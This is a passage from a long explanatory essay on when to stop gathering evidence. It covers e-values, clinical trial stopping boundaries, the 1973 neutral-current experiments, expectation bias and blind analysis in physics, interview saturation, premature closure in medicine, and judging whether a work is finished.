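Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald replied that this result depends on where the prior probabilities come from. In Rouder's simulations, the computer generates the true effects from the same prior that the analyst uses. In the coin example, the odds of 18 to 1 depend on there being as many biased coins as fair ones. If every coin in the box were fair, every coin that ended at the upper bound would be wrongly judged biased. Researchers often choose a prior because it is a convenient default, not because they believe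 it, and then their odds are not guaranteed to be right. Some default priors also depend on the design of the experiment, such as the planned number of observations, so the stopping rule does matter for a Bayesian who uses one of them.

De Heide and Grünwald don't show that Rouder made a mistake. A Bayesian who really believes her prior has no reason, by her own standards, to worry about when she stopped collecting data. But readers who don't share her prior might reasonably want assurance that doesn't depend on it.

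Some Bayesians also recommend stopping when an estimate is precise enough. *Optional stopping in data collection* (2013) argues for this rule over stopping when a p-value or a Bayes factor reaches a critical level. A researcher following it might toss the coin until her interval for *p* is narrower than 0.1. She still looks at the data as she goes, but she isn't waiting for them to favour one answer.

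### E-values

An e-value gives such an assurance. It is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. The ratio in Wald's test is an example. If the coin is fair, the next toss is equally likely to multiply the ratio by 1.4 or by 0.6, which average to 1.

A gambler could produce the same numbers. She starts with £1 and bets 40% of her money on heads each time, at even odds. If the coin is fair, she can't expect to gain anything from these bets, so getting rich would be evidence that the coin isn't fair.

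By Ville's inequality, if the coin is fair, the probability that her money *ever* reaches *c* pounds is at most 1/*c*. To see why, suppose she quits if she reaches £20. Quitting doesn't make fair bets favourable, so however long she is allowed to play, she will have £1 on average at the end. If her chance of having reached £20 is *q*, her average must be at least 20*q*, so *q* can't be more than 1/20. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis only when her e-value reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false positive, however often she looks at the data and whatever makes her stop.

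This is essentially the limit that Savage offered Armitage, and people who care about error rates now use it. It also applies to a Bayes factor against a single null hypothesis, such as "the coin is fair", if the researcher fixed a proper prior for the alternative beforehand. The limit doesn't apply to Armitage's example because the prior there treats every average from minus infinity to infinity as equally likely. Such a prior isn't proper, since its probabilities don't add up to 1.

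Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies that compared two groups with no real difference and looked at the data 100 times. Stopping at the first p-value below 5% gave false positives in 37.6% of the studies, compared with 2.2% for an e-value procedure. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) applies the approach to surveys in which people choose between invented profiles with randomly varied attributes. In its simulations, the attributes have no effect on the choices, and the analyst tests after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Conventional p-values produce too many false positives under this schedule, and the paper proposes replacements that stay valid at every look.

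The 2.2% also points to a drawback of the protection, since a procedure that makes fewer false positives than it is allowed to will usually miss more real effects. After 9 heads and 3 tails the gambler has £4.46, which corresponds to a p-value of 1/4.46, or 0.22. This is much weaker evidence than 0.073 or 0.033, because it has to hold for every stopping rule. She did this well partly because she happened to bet on a bias of 0.7. If she had split her £1 evenly over every possible bias, she would have only £1.43. The older methods are often better for someone who can fix a plan and stick to it, while e-values are more useful to someone who doesn't know how long her money or interest will last.

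### Ending a clinical trial early

People who run medical trials often can't wait for a fixed number of patients, because if a new treatment is clearly better, the patients who aren't getting it are worse off. Yet many trials in the 1970s had no formal rule for stopping. Pocock reports a survey of cancer trials in which 33 of 40 investigators had looked at interim results, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

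Pocock illustrates his own method with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, which he analyses as if the plan had been to look at the data five times, once after about every 25 patients. At the fifth look, tumours had responded to treatment in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The p-value of about 0.04 would have been significant if this had been the only look, but with five looks the threshold is 0.0158, so he calls the difference interesting but inconclusive.

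Under the Haybittle–Peto boundary, a trial stops early only if an interim p-value is 0.001 or less, and the final analysis keeps the usual 5% threshold. The interim threshold is so strict that the early looks add very little to the total risk. In the lymphoma trial, none of the first four p-values came close to 0.001, so the trial would have continued to the end, and the final 0.04 would have counted as significant. The two boundaries lead to opposite conclusions from the same data, which is a good reason to choose one before the trial starts. Some investigators think the Haybittle–Peto boundary makes it too hard to stop.

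A third boundary, from Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, becomes less strict as the trial goes on. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes a version with two looks, in which the first threshold is strict and the last is close to the ordinary one. All three boundaries are easiest to use when the looks come on schedule, but in 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed how to spread the permitted risk over a trial without fixing the number of looks in advance. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) reports that statisticians argued for two decades about the best way to spread it, and that most favoured the conservative boundaries by about 2000. Today a committee independent of the investigators often reviews the interim results.

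These boundaries control false positives, but they don't make the estimated benefit accurate. Dirk Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials that investigators had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but weren't stopped early for benefit. The estimated effects were much larger in the trials stopped early. If a treatment cut the risk of a bad outcome by 20% in the other trials, the reduction in the trials stopped early was about 43% on average. The gap was largest in small trials, and a formal stopping rule didn't remove it.

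For example, suppose a treatment saves 10 lives per 1,000 patients, but chance makes each half of a trial equally likely to show 0, 10 or 20. If investigators stop at halfway whenever they see 20, every trial that stops early shows twice the true benefit. The trials that continue average 5 in the first half and 10 in the second, so their overall average is 7.5.

The example also illustrates a reply to Bassler and colleagues. The trials that continue report too low a figure, 7.5 instead of the true 10, because they are the ones with disappointing early results. Comparing 20 with 7.5 therefore exaggerates the error from stopping early. Manjula Schou and Ian Marschner argued in 2013 that combining all the trials balances the two errors. In the example, a third of the trials stop with half the patients and report 20, and the rest report 7.5. Weighting each trial by its number of patients gives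 an average of exactly 10.

Early stopping needn't bias a review that includes every trial, but a doctor who reads about one trial that stopped early should still expect the real benefit to be smaller than the reported one. Avoiding bias in the review also depends on other trials taking place, and these may be hard to justify after an impressive early result.

Systematic reviews also have a stopping problem, because reviewers often update them when a new trial appears, and each update is another look at the accumulating data. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* describes a method that applies stopping boundaries like those used in trials to meta-analyses. Gluud and Thorlund, who helped develop it, complain that many reviews make no such adjustment. In 2017 an expert panel advised Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in medicine, against using the method.

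### What the rules take for granted

All of these rules work only if the question stays the same. Mayo describes a researcher whose trial shows no benefit and who then searches patient subgroups until she finds one that did better on the treatment. Each subgroup adds another chance of a false positive, which a boundary for interim looks doesn't account for. Pocock's boundary for the lymphoma trial covered tumour response, but investigators also cared about survival and side effects. Pocock recommended giving one outcome priority and didn't expect doctors to stop a trial on a significance test alone.

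The rules also need a model that gives the probability of the data under each hypothesis. Wald's test assumes that the coin is either fair or has a 0.7 probability of heads. If the true probability is 0.6, the inspector will choose 0.7 a little over a third of the time and "fair" otherwise, and both answers are wrong. E-values also need a model, because the gambler's bets are fair only if the tosses behave as they would under the null hypothesis. Patra and Jha give the example of a reading app that only some schools volunteer to use. If pupils at those schools improve more, the cause may be enthusiastic teachers, and even careful monitoring of the scores can't rule that out.

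Finally, someone has to choose the error rates. With rates of 1% and 10% instead of 5% and 20%, Wald's bounds would be 90 and 0.10, and the test would end after 14 straight heads instead of 9. The formula converts error rates into bounds but gives no reason to prefer one pair of rates to another. Choosing the rates is the value judgment Rudner said scientists can't avoid, and it is easy to overlook when everyone in a field uses 5%.

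A bridge inspector can often meet all three conditions, because she knows what she is looking for, can pick joints at random, and can ask the bridge's owner how much risk he will accept. But a historian who wants to know why an earlier owner ignored a warning about the bridge can't list in advance the documents she might find, or say how probable each would be if he had been careless or if he had been short of money.

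## How investigators stop without a formal rule

A historian studying why a bridge's earlier owner ignored a warning might stop when she has found an explanation she believes, or when the last few boxes of letters she read added nothing. Physicists can calculate probabilities that she can't, but they also have to decide when they have ruled out enough mistakes in their own work, and Wald's test doesn't help with that.

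### Two experiments on neutrinos

Peter Galison, a historian of physics, wrote his doctoral thesis, *How Experiments End* (1981), about how evidence from an experiment persuades the people performing it. One case in his 1987 book of the same title is the discovery of weak neutral currents, which he had also described in *How the first neutral-current experiments ended* (1983).

Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost everything but occasionally hit an atomic nucleus. In the collisions physicists knew about in 1970, the neutrino turned into a muon, which leaves a long track in a detector, and the nucleus emitted a shower of particles called hadrons. In a neutral-current collision, the neutrino would remain a neutrino and escape unseen, so the detector would record only the shower. Most physicists thought this didn't happen, because experimenters had looked for neutral currents in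 the decays of other particles and found almost none. In 1971 Gerard 't Hooft proved that a theory predicting them was mathematically sound, and theorists began urging experimenters to look for them.

At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, a large collaboration was already photographing neutrino collisions in Gargamelle, a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. Some photographs showed a shower and no muon. The physicists first attributed these to neutrons, which neutrinos knock out of the magnets and floor around the tank. A neutron leaves no trail as it enters, and its shower looks like one made by a neutrino. The collaboration had photographs of neutral currents from the start, but its members took almost a year and a half to convince themselves that the photographs showed them.

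They first looked at where the showers occurred. The liquid absorbs neutrons, so showers made by neutrons should become rarer farther from the walls, whereas neutrinos hit nuclei about equally often everywhere. In January 1973 Paul Musset reported that the showers without muons occurred fairly evenly throughout the tank. The group still claimed only an upper limit on how common neutral currents could be.

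The same month, a scanner in Aachen noticed an odd photograph and misclassified it. A research student, Franz Hasert, looked again and saw a single electron that a neutrino seemed to have hit. Few other processes produce a similar picture. *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025) puts the number of such events expected from ordinary collisions at 0.03, so there was about a 3% chance that those collisions would produce at least one. Experimenters who had built their careers on single striking photographs found it very persuasive. Textbooks still print the picture, but *Neutrino Interactions* (2008) points out that it was not the discovery measurement, because the reaction is rare and offers little corroborating information.

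By mid-March the group had discarded all the low-energy showers, which neutrons were most likely to have caused. This left 130 neutrino events without a muon and 551 with one, a ratio of 0.24. Theorists had calculated that the ratio should be above 0.18. The group still had to find out how many of the 130 events neutrons had caused.

André Rousset's way of estimating this convinced many of his colleagues. Suppose that 75% of the neutrons produced inside the tank also hit something inside it, so that a photograph shows both where the neutron came from and the shower it made. The other 25% escape. If as many neutrons enter the tank as leave it, there will be 25 showers of unseen origin for every 75 whose origin is visible. In general, if *p* is a neutron's chance of hitting something before it escapes:

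showers of unseen origin / showers of visible origin = (1 − *p*)/*p*

The group could calculate *p* from the size of the tank and the distance neutrons usually travel in the liquid, and could count the showers of visible origin. Even after the physicists made the calculation more realistic, neutrons explained no more than 20% of the excess.

Other members relied more on computer simulations, or held out until someone had dealt with their particular worry. One physicist recalled that André Lagarrigue, a leader of the collaboration, came into his office almost every day with a new possible source of error. Galison finds no single moment of discovery. The group still had doubts in early July, when its members heard that an American group was close behind them. Many told Galison that this news tipped the decision to publish. Musset announced the discovery on 19 July 1973, although at least one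 colleague thought the paper wasn't yet convincing enough.

The American group, at Fermilab near Chicago, had a different problem, because muons could fly out of the side of its detector and make ordinary collisions look like neutral currents. After correcting for this with a simulation, the group found a ratio of neutral-current to ordinary events of 0.42, then 0.29 with more data. David Cline and Alfred Mann distrusted the result and rebuilt the detector to catch more muons. The new detector used 13 inches of steel to stop hadrons, instead of four feet of iron. Hadrons that got through the steel looked like muons, so the group counted many neutral-current events as ordinary ones. The ratio fell to about 0.05, and by mid-November the physicists had drafted a paper reporting no sign of neutral currents.

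They had estimated that 13% of hadrons got through. The true figure was more than twice that, but nobody calculated it rigorously until December. Galison gives several reasons for the delay, including pressure to publish and a lack of data on how hadrons behave in iron. Another is that Cline's subgroup was finding what it expected, since Cline had spent much of his career showing how rare neutral currents were.

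Fermilab's director had advised the group to wait. On 13 December Cline wrote in a memorandum, "At present I don't see how to make these effects go away." The rigorous calculation gave a ratio as high as 12 to 15%. Other physicists joked that the group had discovered "alternating neutral currents". By mid-1974, according to *Neutrino. History of a unique particle* (2012), the CERN group had doubled its data and both groups had confirmed the discovery.

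The sociologist Andrew Pickering argued that the discovery was only a change in how physicists interpreted such events. Galison agrees that the decision to stop was a social process but thinks it rested on good evidence, and Allan Franklin sided with him in a 1988 review of his book. Cline's memorandum supports Galison, because Cline gave up a view he had held for years. But Cline knew that CERN had announced the opposite of his result, so his change of mind was not an independent check.

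### Checking until the result looks right

Franklin writes that it is reasonable to stop looking for errors when a result agrees with earlier measurements or with accepted theory. This has some merit, since a result that contradicts good earlier work is more likely to be wrong. But suppose the true value of a quantity is 100 and everyone believes it is 97. An experimenter's apparatus has two faults she doesn't know about, one that adds 3 to her reading and one that subtracts 3. She gets 100, which looks too high, so she looks for a fault that could have raised it. She finds the first fault, corrects it, gets 97 and stops. She was right to correct it, but her answer is now wrong because the second fault remains. If she had found the second fault first, she would have got 103 and kept searching.

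An investigator who keeps correcting her work until it agrees with an earlier result makes an error that, unlike optional stopping, can occur after she has collected all her data. This error also makes later measurements less useful as checks. If ten experimenters each correct their work until it matches the first measurement, their agreement adds little evidence for it.

Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes several real cases. The first physicists to measure the pressure of light, Nichols and Hull, reported that it agreed with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Later physicists found that Nichols and Hull had used a wrong constant and taken some logarithms to the wrong base. Correcting these mistakes increased the disagreement to 10%. Jeng suspects that Nichols and Hull would have checked their calculations more carefully if the mistakes had made the agreement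 worse.

In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's *g*-factor, a number that relates its magnetism to its rotation. They expected 1 and got 1.02, give or take 0.10, but the true value is about 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently measured 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing about their result, he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. Galison guesses that Einstein and de Haas corrected the errors that raised their value but not the ones that lowered it.

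The best-known case concerns Robert Millikan, who measured the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops in an electric field. His value was about 0.6% too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In his 1974 graduation speech *Cargo Cult Science*, the physicist Richard Feynman claimed that later measurements were each a little higher than the last until they settled at the right value. He thought that people who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a reason to reject it, and those who got a closer number "didn't look so hard".

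The published values don't fit this story very well. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists the ones its author could find. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan's value was 1.592 and the modern one is 1.602. Later measurements gave 1.592 in 1928, 1.599 in 1929 and 1.603 in 1931, which is slightly too high. This looks more like a jump than a slow climb. The likely cause is a new X-ray method that didn't depend on the viscosity of air. According to NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, the disagreement between the two methods led physicists to find Millikan's mistake.

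Feynman could still be right about how some experimenters behaved, because a published value doesn't reveal how hard anyone searched for errors. A less embarrassing explanation for the values that stayed low is also available: Millikan claimed much more precision than he had, so his successors had reason to trust his number too much. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) partly blames his selection of data for this. Millikan wrote that he had reported every drop from 60 consecutive days, but as Jeng notes, his notebooks show that he left some out, a few of them only because their charge was too far from the value he believed was right.

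Better evidence comes from a case in which everyone knew the right answer. The ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, should be exactly 1 if all the calibrations are correct. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found that the reported values were suspiciously close to 1. If the experimenters had estimated their errors correctly, such close agreement had only a 1 in 200 chance of occurring. The published values of some other quantities cluster around one figure for years and then move to another. One of these, a measure of a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter, changed by eight standard deviations around 1973.

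Sudden changes like this are harder to interpret. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) discusses four quantities whose measurements fit the earlier averages better than they fit the values accepted later, as you would expect if experimenters were steering towards the average. But the big shifts came with large improvements in accuracy, which suggests that physicists had switched to better techniques.

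### Hiding the answer

An experimenter who doesn't know her result can't stop when it looks right. In the 1930s the physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, using an apparatus with one crucial angle. He had his instrument maker keep the exact angle from him until he had finished everything else. This is an early example of blind analysis, in which researchers hide the final result from themselves until the analysis is essentially complete.

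William Fairbank's group at Stanford had measured the electric charge on small niobium spheres and found values very close to 0 and to plus and minus one third of an electron's charge. Free quarks would have charges of a third, but nobody else could find any. The calculations were complicated enough that the physicists' hopes could have influenced them, so the group added a random number to the data and redid the calculations without knowing the number. When the physicists subtracted it afterward, they got charges of 0.19 and 0.25, which didn't fit the quark model or any other major theory.

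When a secret number is added to her result, an experimenter can still see that a correction lowers the result by 3, but not whether it brings the true figure closer to 97. So she has no reason to search harder for faults that raise the result than for faults that lower it.

*A precision measurement of the muon decay parameter delta* (2011), which reports a blind analysis, argues that hiding the answer doesn't impede the work, because the value of a measurement contains no information about whether it is correct. This seems too strong, since an implausible value can suggest an error, as when a scale gives a person's weight as four tonnes. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* warns that blinding can severely hinder the search for errors and can keep people from studying unexpected events in the hidden part of the data. Blinding makes most sense when experimenters already understand their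 apparatus well, which the Fermilab group did not in 1973.

Blind analysis also doesn't determine how many checks are enough. If the Fermilab physicists had hidden their ratio, they would have been less tempted to stop at 0.05, but someone would still have had to suspect that more than 13% of the hadrons were getting through the steel.

### When interviews yield nothing new

Researchers who interview people about their lives often have no expected value to aim for. Many stop at "saturation", which now often means that new interviews have stopped producing new themes. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 for researchers building a theory from their data. They used the word more strictly, to mean that more data no longer helped to develop a category in the theory.

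Greg Guest, Emily Namey and Mario Chen proposed a simple way to measure this in 2020. The researcher counts the themes in her first few interviews and checks how many new ones each later batch adds. Suppose the first four interviews contain 40 themes. The next two add five, or 12.5% of the original number, so she continues. The two after that add two, or 5%. With a threshold of 5% she could stop after these eight interviews, but if she had decided to wait for a batch with no new themes, she would have to go on.

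Studies of saturation tend to find that it takes few interviews. In 2006 Guest and two colleagues looked back at 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria and found that about nine in ten of the themes had appeared by the twelfth. Monique Hennink and Bonnie Kaiser reviewed 23 tests of saturation in 2022. Most reached it within 9 to 17 interviews, especially when the people interviewed were similar and the research question was narrow. But the number also depends on whether the goal is to identify issues or to understand them. In an earlier study of 25 interviews, Hennink, Kaiser and Vincent Marconi had heard the full range of issues by the ninth, but needed between 16 and 24 to understand what the issues meant to people.

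Researchers who cite these figures to justify stopping at 12 interviews face the same problem as the bridge inspector with her 12 joints. If 25% of the people they might interview would mention a theme, the chance that none of the 12 interviewees mentions it is only 3%. If 5% would mention it, the chance is 0.95¹², or 54%. Interviewing friends of the first few people makes missing a theme more likely, because friends often say similar things. The studies also mostly measure saturation against the themes that the same researchers found in the full set of interviews, so a theme that nobody mentioned or noticed doesn't count as missing.

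Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke published a more basic objection in 2021. They argue that researchers produce themes by interpreting what people said, rather than finding them ready-made in the transcripts, and that someone with different questions could always find something new in the same interviews. On this view, whether anything new turns up depends partly on the researcher. If the historian is looking for signs that the bridge's owner was careless, she may put aside ten letters about his debts and conclude that the archive contains nothing more of use. The physicists at CERN did something similar when they first attributed their neutral-current photographs to neutrons.

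Saturation can still be useful despite Braun and Clarke's objection. If a hospital is listing the common reasons patients miss appointments, and ten interviews in a row add nothing new, that is some evidence that the list covers the common reasons. It is much weaker evidence that the hospital understands why patients stay away.

### The feeling of having understood

The historian may also stop because the owner's behaviour suddenly makes sense to her. In "Explanation as Orgasm" (1998), the psychologist Alison Gopnik compares this feeling to sexual pleasure. Orgasm encourages people to have sex, which can lead to reproduction, and she thinks the satisfaction of explaining something similarly encourages people, especially young children, to build accurate theories of what causes what. People can also enjoy a false explanation, just as they can enjoy sex without having children. Gopnik claims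 that the feeling led to true theories often enough, in the conditions in which humans evolved, for the drive to be useful.

The philosopher J. D. Trout is more pessimistic. In "Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding" (2002), he argues that the sense of understanding often comes from overconfidence and from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known. For Trout, a good explanation is an accurate one, and the sense of understanding is a poor guide to accuracy. For example, a doctor who blamed a fever on too much blood could have felt that he understood it perfectly well.

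Gopnik and Trout are compatible up to a point, because a feeling can be useful to a child learning about falling blocks and misleading to an adult thinking about the economy. But neither of them is mainly concerned with stopping. C. Thi Nguyen is, in "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have limited time and attention, so they can't investigate everything thoroughly and need some quick way to decide when to stop.
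2. One quick way is to stop when a matter feels clear. Confusion is a signal to keep thinking, and a sense of clarity is a signal that one has thought enough.
3. The sense of clarity can occur without real understanding.
4. So someone who wants people to stop thinking can give them a system of ideas designed to feel clear.

In the third step, Nguyen says that someone who really understands something can see how its parts connect, explain new cases easily and communicate it to others. A designer can imitate all of this. A conspiracy theory, for example, gives its followers an easy and enjoyable way to explain almost any event. Nguyen's other main example is large institutions' use of numbers. A student's average grade is easy to compare and pass on because it leaves out nearly everything about what she learned. He compares such systems to junk food, whose makers exploit a taste for sugar that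 once helped people find nourishing food.

This argument also explains why the problem is hard to notice. People decide what to examine partly by whether it seems unclear, so they are least likely to examine ideas that feel very clear. Nguyen suggests being suspicious when an idea feels unusually clear and satisfying, much as people learn to be wary of unusually delicious snacks. This can't be a complete solution, since true ideas can be clear too, and anyone who reopened every clear question would be unable to stop, like the woman who keeps checking her stove.

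The second step is a psychological claim with some experimental support. In 2011 Valerie Thompson and colleagues had people answer reasoning problems quickly, rate how right the answer felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider. The more right the first answer felt, the less time people spent reconsidering it and the less often they changed it. These were short puzzles, so the finding may not apply to a conspiracy theory that someone has believed for years.

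### Half of the facts

People may stop inquiring even without a manufactured sense of clarity. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) tested whether people notice that relevant information is missing. They had 1,261 Americans read about an imaginary school that was running out of water and could either merge with another school or stay separate and hope for a different solution. The control group read arguments on both sides. One treatment group read only the arguments for merging and another only the arguments for staying separate, so each got about half of the information.

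People who read half of the arguments thought they had about as much of the information they needed as people who read all of them, and they considered themselves just as competent to decide. Their recommendations depended heavily on which half they read. Nearly nine in ten of those who read only the arguments for merging the schools recommended it, compared with about a quarter of those who read only the arguments against and a little over half of those who read both sides. People who read only one side were also more confident in their recommendations than people who read both, and most participants expected other people to decide as they had.

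Some people in the treatment groups then read the other half. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected them to stick to their first answer. Most did, but enough switched that the overall split came to resemble the control group's. So the participants weren't especially stubborn. According to Neuroscience News, Fletcher's explanation is that people generally don't stop to consider whether there might be more to know, and will accept a few pieces of information that seem to fit together.

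In the participants' defense, a person who reads an article about a decision may reasonably assume that it covers the main considerations. The experiment also measured what people thought about their information, not whether they would have looked for more if the decision had been theirs. The school was imaginary, and The Psychologist notes that future research could look at subjects people already know or feel strongly about. Still, the experiment makes it hard to rely on the thought "I would have noticed if something important were missing".

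### Doctors who stop too early

Doctors also sometimes stop too early, even though they know a lot about their subject and have strong reasons to get it right. They call it premature closure when a doctor settles on a diagnosis and no longer considers reasonable alternatives. For example, a doctor might decide that a patient's chest pain comes from a strained muscle, which explains why it hurts to move, and never check for a blood clot in the lung.

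In 2005, Mark Graber and two colleagues examined 100 cases of diagnostic error in internal medicine. Mistakes in thinking contributed to 74 of them, and the most common was premature closure. The doctors usually knew enough medicine to think of the right diagnosis but had stopped looking for it.

The study's obvious weakness is that its researchers already knew every diagnosis was wrong. If a doctor makes the right diagnosis after ten minutes and stops, nobody calls it premature. In a 2017 study, Laura Zwaan and colleagues gave doctors case histories to review and varied whether the outcome implied that the original diagnosis was right. The reviewers found about twice as many biases when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was wrong, although the doctor in the case had reasoned in the same way. Graber's figures therefore show that many doctors who made mistakes had stopped early, but not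 how often stopping early leads to mistakes.

Ashley Meyer and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by measuring confidence directly. They asked 118 doctors to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors were right about 55% of the time on the easier cases and 6% of the time on the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests. If the doctors were using confidence to decide when to stop, they had little indication that they were almost always wrong on the harder cases.

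### When to trust the feeling

Experienced people often seem to know when they have seen enough, and sometimes they are right. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who could glance at a burning building and choose a good plan without comparing it with others. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting how intuition goes wrong. In their 2009 joint paper, "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", they found that they mostly agreed.

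Kahneman and Klein concluded that a person's intuition is likely to be good when two conditions hold. Her surroundings must be regular enough for the cues she can observe to reliably predict what happens next. She must also have had the chance to learn those connections through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players and fire commanders meet both conditions fairly well. People who pick stocks or predict distant political events don't, however long they have been doing it, because there is too little regularity to learn. Kahneman and Klein also warn that the strength of the feeling doesn't show whether the conditions hold, since people can be just as confident when they don't.

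Kahneman later compared anaesthetists, who usually see the effects of what they do within minutes, with radiologists, who seldom find out whether they were right about a scan and so have less opportunity to learn from their mistakes. Weather forecasters also get quick feedback, because they give a probability of rain and find out the next day whether it rained. Studies of American forecasters in the 1970s found that when they gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time.

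To trust her feeling that she has enough evidence, a person needs to have found out how often she was wrong when she stopped with that feeling, and preferably what she would have discovered by continuing. Having seen many cases isn't sufficient, even if she learned how they turned out. The physicists at CERN couldn't have had this feedback, because they were looking for an effect that nobody had established. A historian may write about dozens of dead bridge owners without learning whether she was right about any of them.

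Feedback can even teach someone to stop too soon. Suppose 95 of every 100 patients who come to a doctor with a certain cough have a virus and get better by themselves, while the other five have something serious. If the doctor stops looking as soon as she thinks of a virus, she will be right 95 times, and each recovery will make the habit feel more reliable. To learn about the cases she missed, she would have to hear about the other five patients, and some of them will have gone to a different doctor.

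## Whether the two judgments differ in kind

A doctor who stopped looking too early can't find her mistake by rereading her notes, because the patient has gone to someone else. A painter who stopped too early can at least look at the painting again. This contrast suggests an argument that judging whether a work is finished differs from judging whether evidence is enough:

1. Whether a work is finished depends on the work and on its maker's aims.
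2. The maker can consult both.
3. Whether evidence is enough depends partly on evidence that nobody has gathered yet, and on the cost of a mistake.
4. Nobody can discover either of these just by examining the evidence in hand, or a report on it.
5. So someone can be good at judging whether a work is finished without being good at judging whether evidence is enough.

The two skills could still go together in most people, as height and weight do, and the argument doesn't imply that either judgment is harder. The premises also have exceptions. If they had none, they would support the stronger claim that the judgments differ in kind, because only the judgment about evidence would concern what the judge doesn't have in front of her.

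### Artefacts that have to work

The claim that finishing depends on the work and its maker's aims fits paintings well. Trogdon and Livingston note that traditional artistic standards such as proportion and harmony concern how a work's parts relate to the whole, and a painter can see the whole.

It fits useful artefacts less well. Suppose a programmer wants a program that correctly adds any two whole numbers of up to 32 binary digits. She has both the program and her aim in front of her, but whether the program meets the aim depends on what it does with numbers she has never typed in. There are about 18 billion billion possible pairs, so testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. Around 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the general point that testing can show that a program has bugs but not that it has none.

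In practice she tests a sample, as the bridge inspector does. If the program fails on one in 1,000 of the inputs people give it, and she tests 1,000 of those inputs at random, she has a 37% chance of seeing no failure (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). She needs about 3,000 tests to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, the figure holds only while people keep using the program as they did when she chose her sample.

A defender of the argument could reply that the programmer makes two judgments, one about whether the program has all its parts and another about whether it works, and that only the first concerns finishing. But then a program that crashes whenever anyone opens it could count as finished, which few programmers would accept. The defender would also be conceding that being done with a single artefact can take both judgments.

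### Problems without a stopping rule

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that planning problems are "wicked", meaning roughly that they resist any final statement or solution. Wicked problems have no stopping rule. A chess player knows when she has given checkmate, and a student can tell when she has solved an equation, but a planner asked to deal with the queues at a bridge has no such test for when she is finished. The trouble may be too few lanes, too many cars, or too many houses on the wrong side of the river, and each solution she considers changes what she needs to find out. Whatever she does will also keep having further effects for years. Rittel and Webber thought that planners stop for reasons outside the problem, because they run out of time, money or patience.

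If they are right, the planner can't tell that her plan is finished by comparing it with her aims, since working on the plan keeps changing them. For the same reason, she can't tell that she knows enough about the queues. The argument implies that one of these judgments should be open to her in a way that the other isn't, but here both are equally hard for her.

Rittel and Webber's claim is easier to accept about a whole problem than about every task within it. Counting the lorries that cross the bridge in a week has an obvious end. The planner can also finish the planning document. A deadline can be one of the reasons behind a completion disposition, so the plan might be complete on its due date even if nobody thinks it has solved the problem of the queues.

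### What a maker can decide

Makers can't always consult their own aims. Géricault misjudged whether he was done with his painting, and Welles kept changing his mind about what film he was making. But even a maker who knows exactly what she wants may be unable to tell whether she has got it. Suppose a poet is down to two candidates for each of 20 words. That leaves 1,048,576 possible poems (2²⁰), of which she has perhaps tried 30. If she wants the best of them, whether she is finished depends on poems she has never read, much as the state of the bridge depends on joints the inspector has never seen.

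Most poets don't set themselves this aim, and one who did could drop it. If she decides that a good version will do, her decision helps to make the poem finished. The bridge's owner can relax his requirement too. If he will tolerate a 25% rather than a 5% chance of missing four cracked joints, the 12 joints already examined are enough. But this doesn't make the bridge any safer, and the requirement exists to protect the people who cross it.

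The two judgments differ in kind only when the maker answers to nobody else. Her decision can then be part of what makes her work finished, whereas nobody inspecting a bridge can make it sound by deciding that it is, however easy or hard its soundness is to see. But a programmer can't finish a program that her customers rely on by deciding that she no longer minds if it crashes.

### Evidence that is visibly enough

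The premise about evidence that nobody has gathered yet is ambiguous. Suppose an inspector examines 21 joints, which satisfies the owner's original requirement, and finds no cracks, but four of the other 19 joints are cracked. Her chance of missing all four was about 4%. If sufficiency depended on what those 19 joints would *actually* have shown her, her evidence wasn't enough, and neither was that of anyone else who followed a sensible rule and turned out to be wrong. It seems better to say that she had enough evidence and was mistaken. Sufficiency then depends on what further evidence *might* show and how likely each result is, which she can estimate from the number of joints and the record of similar bridges.

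So the inspector can judge that she has enough evidence without knowing what can't be known. But she needs some facts she can't learn from the 21 clean joints, such as how often bridges of this design crack and how many people cross this one.

Someone can also decide in advance how much evidence will be enough. In a trial with a preset stopping boundary, a clerk who knows no medicine could watch the running total and announce when it crosses the boundary. Judging sufficiency would then be as easy as checking that a report has something under every heading. The people who chose the boundary and the statistical model had the harder task, and the clerk can't tell from the total whether they chose well.

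Report forms have the same weakness. If the bridge's owner issued a form with no heading for the foundations, the inspector could fill in every part and still hand in a report that ignores them. Checking a report against a form is the same sort of task as checking a total against a boundary. Judging whether the form was the right one is also the same sort of task as judging whether the boundary was.

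### When the artefact is the evidence

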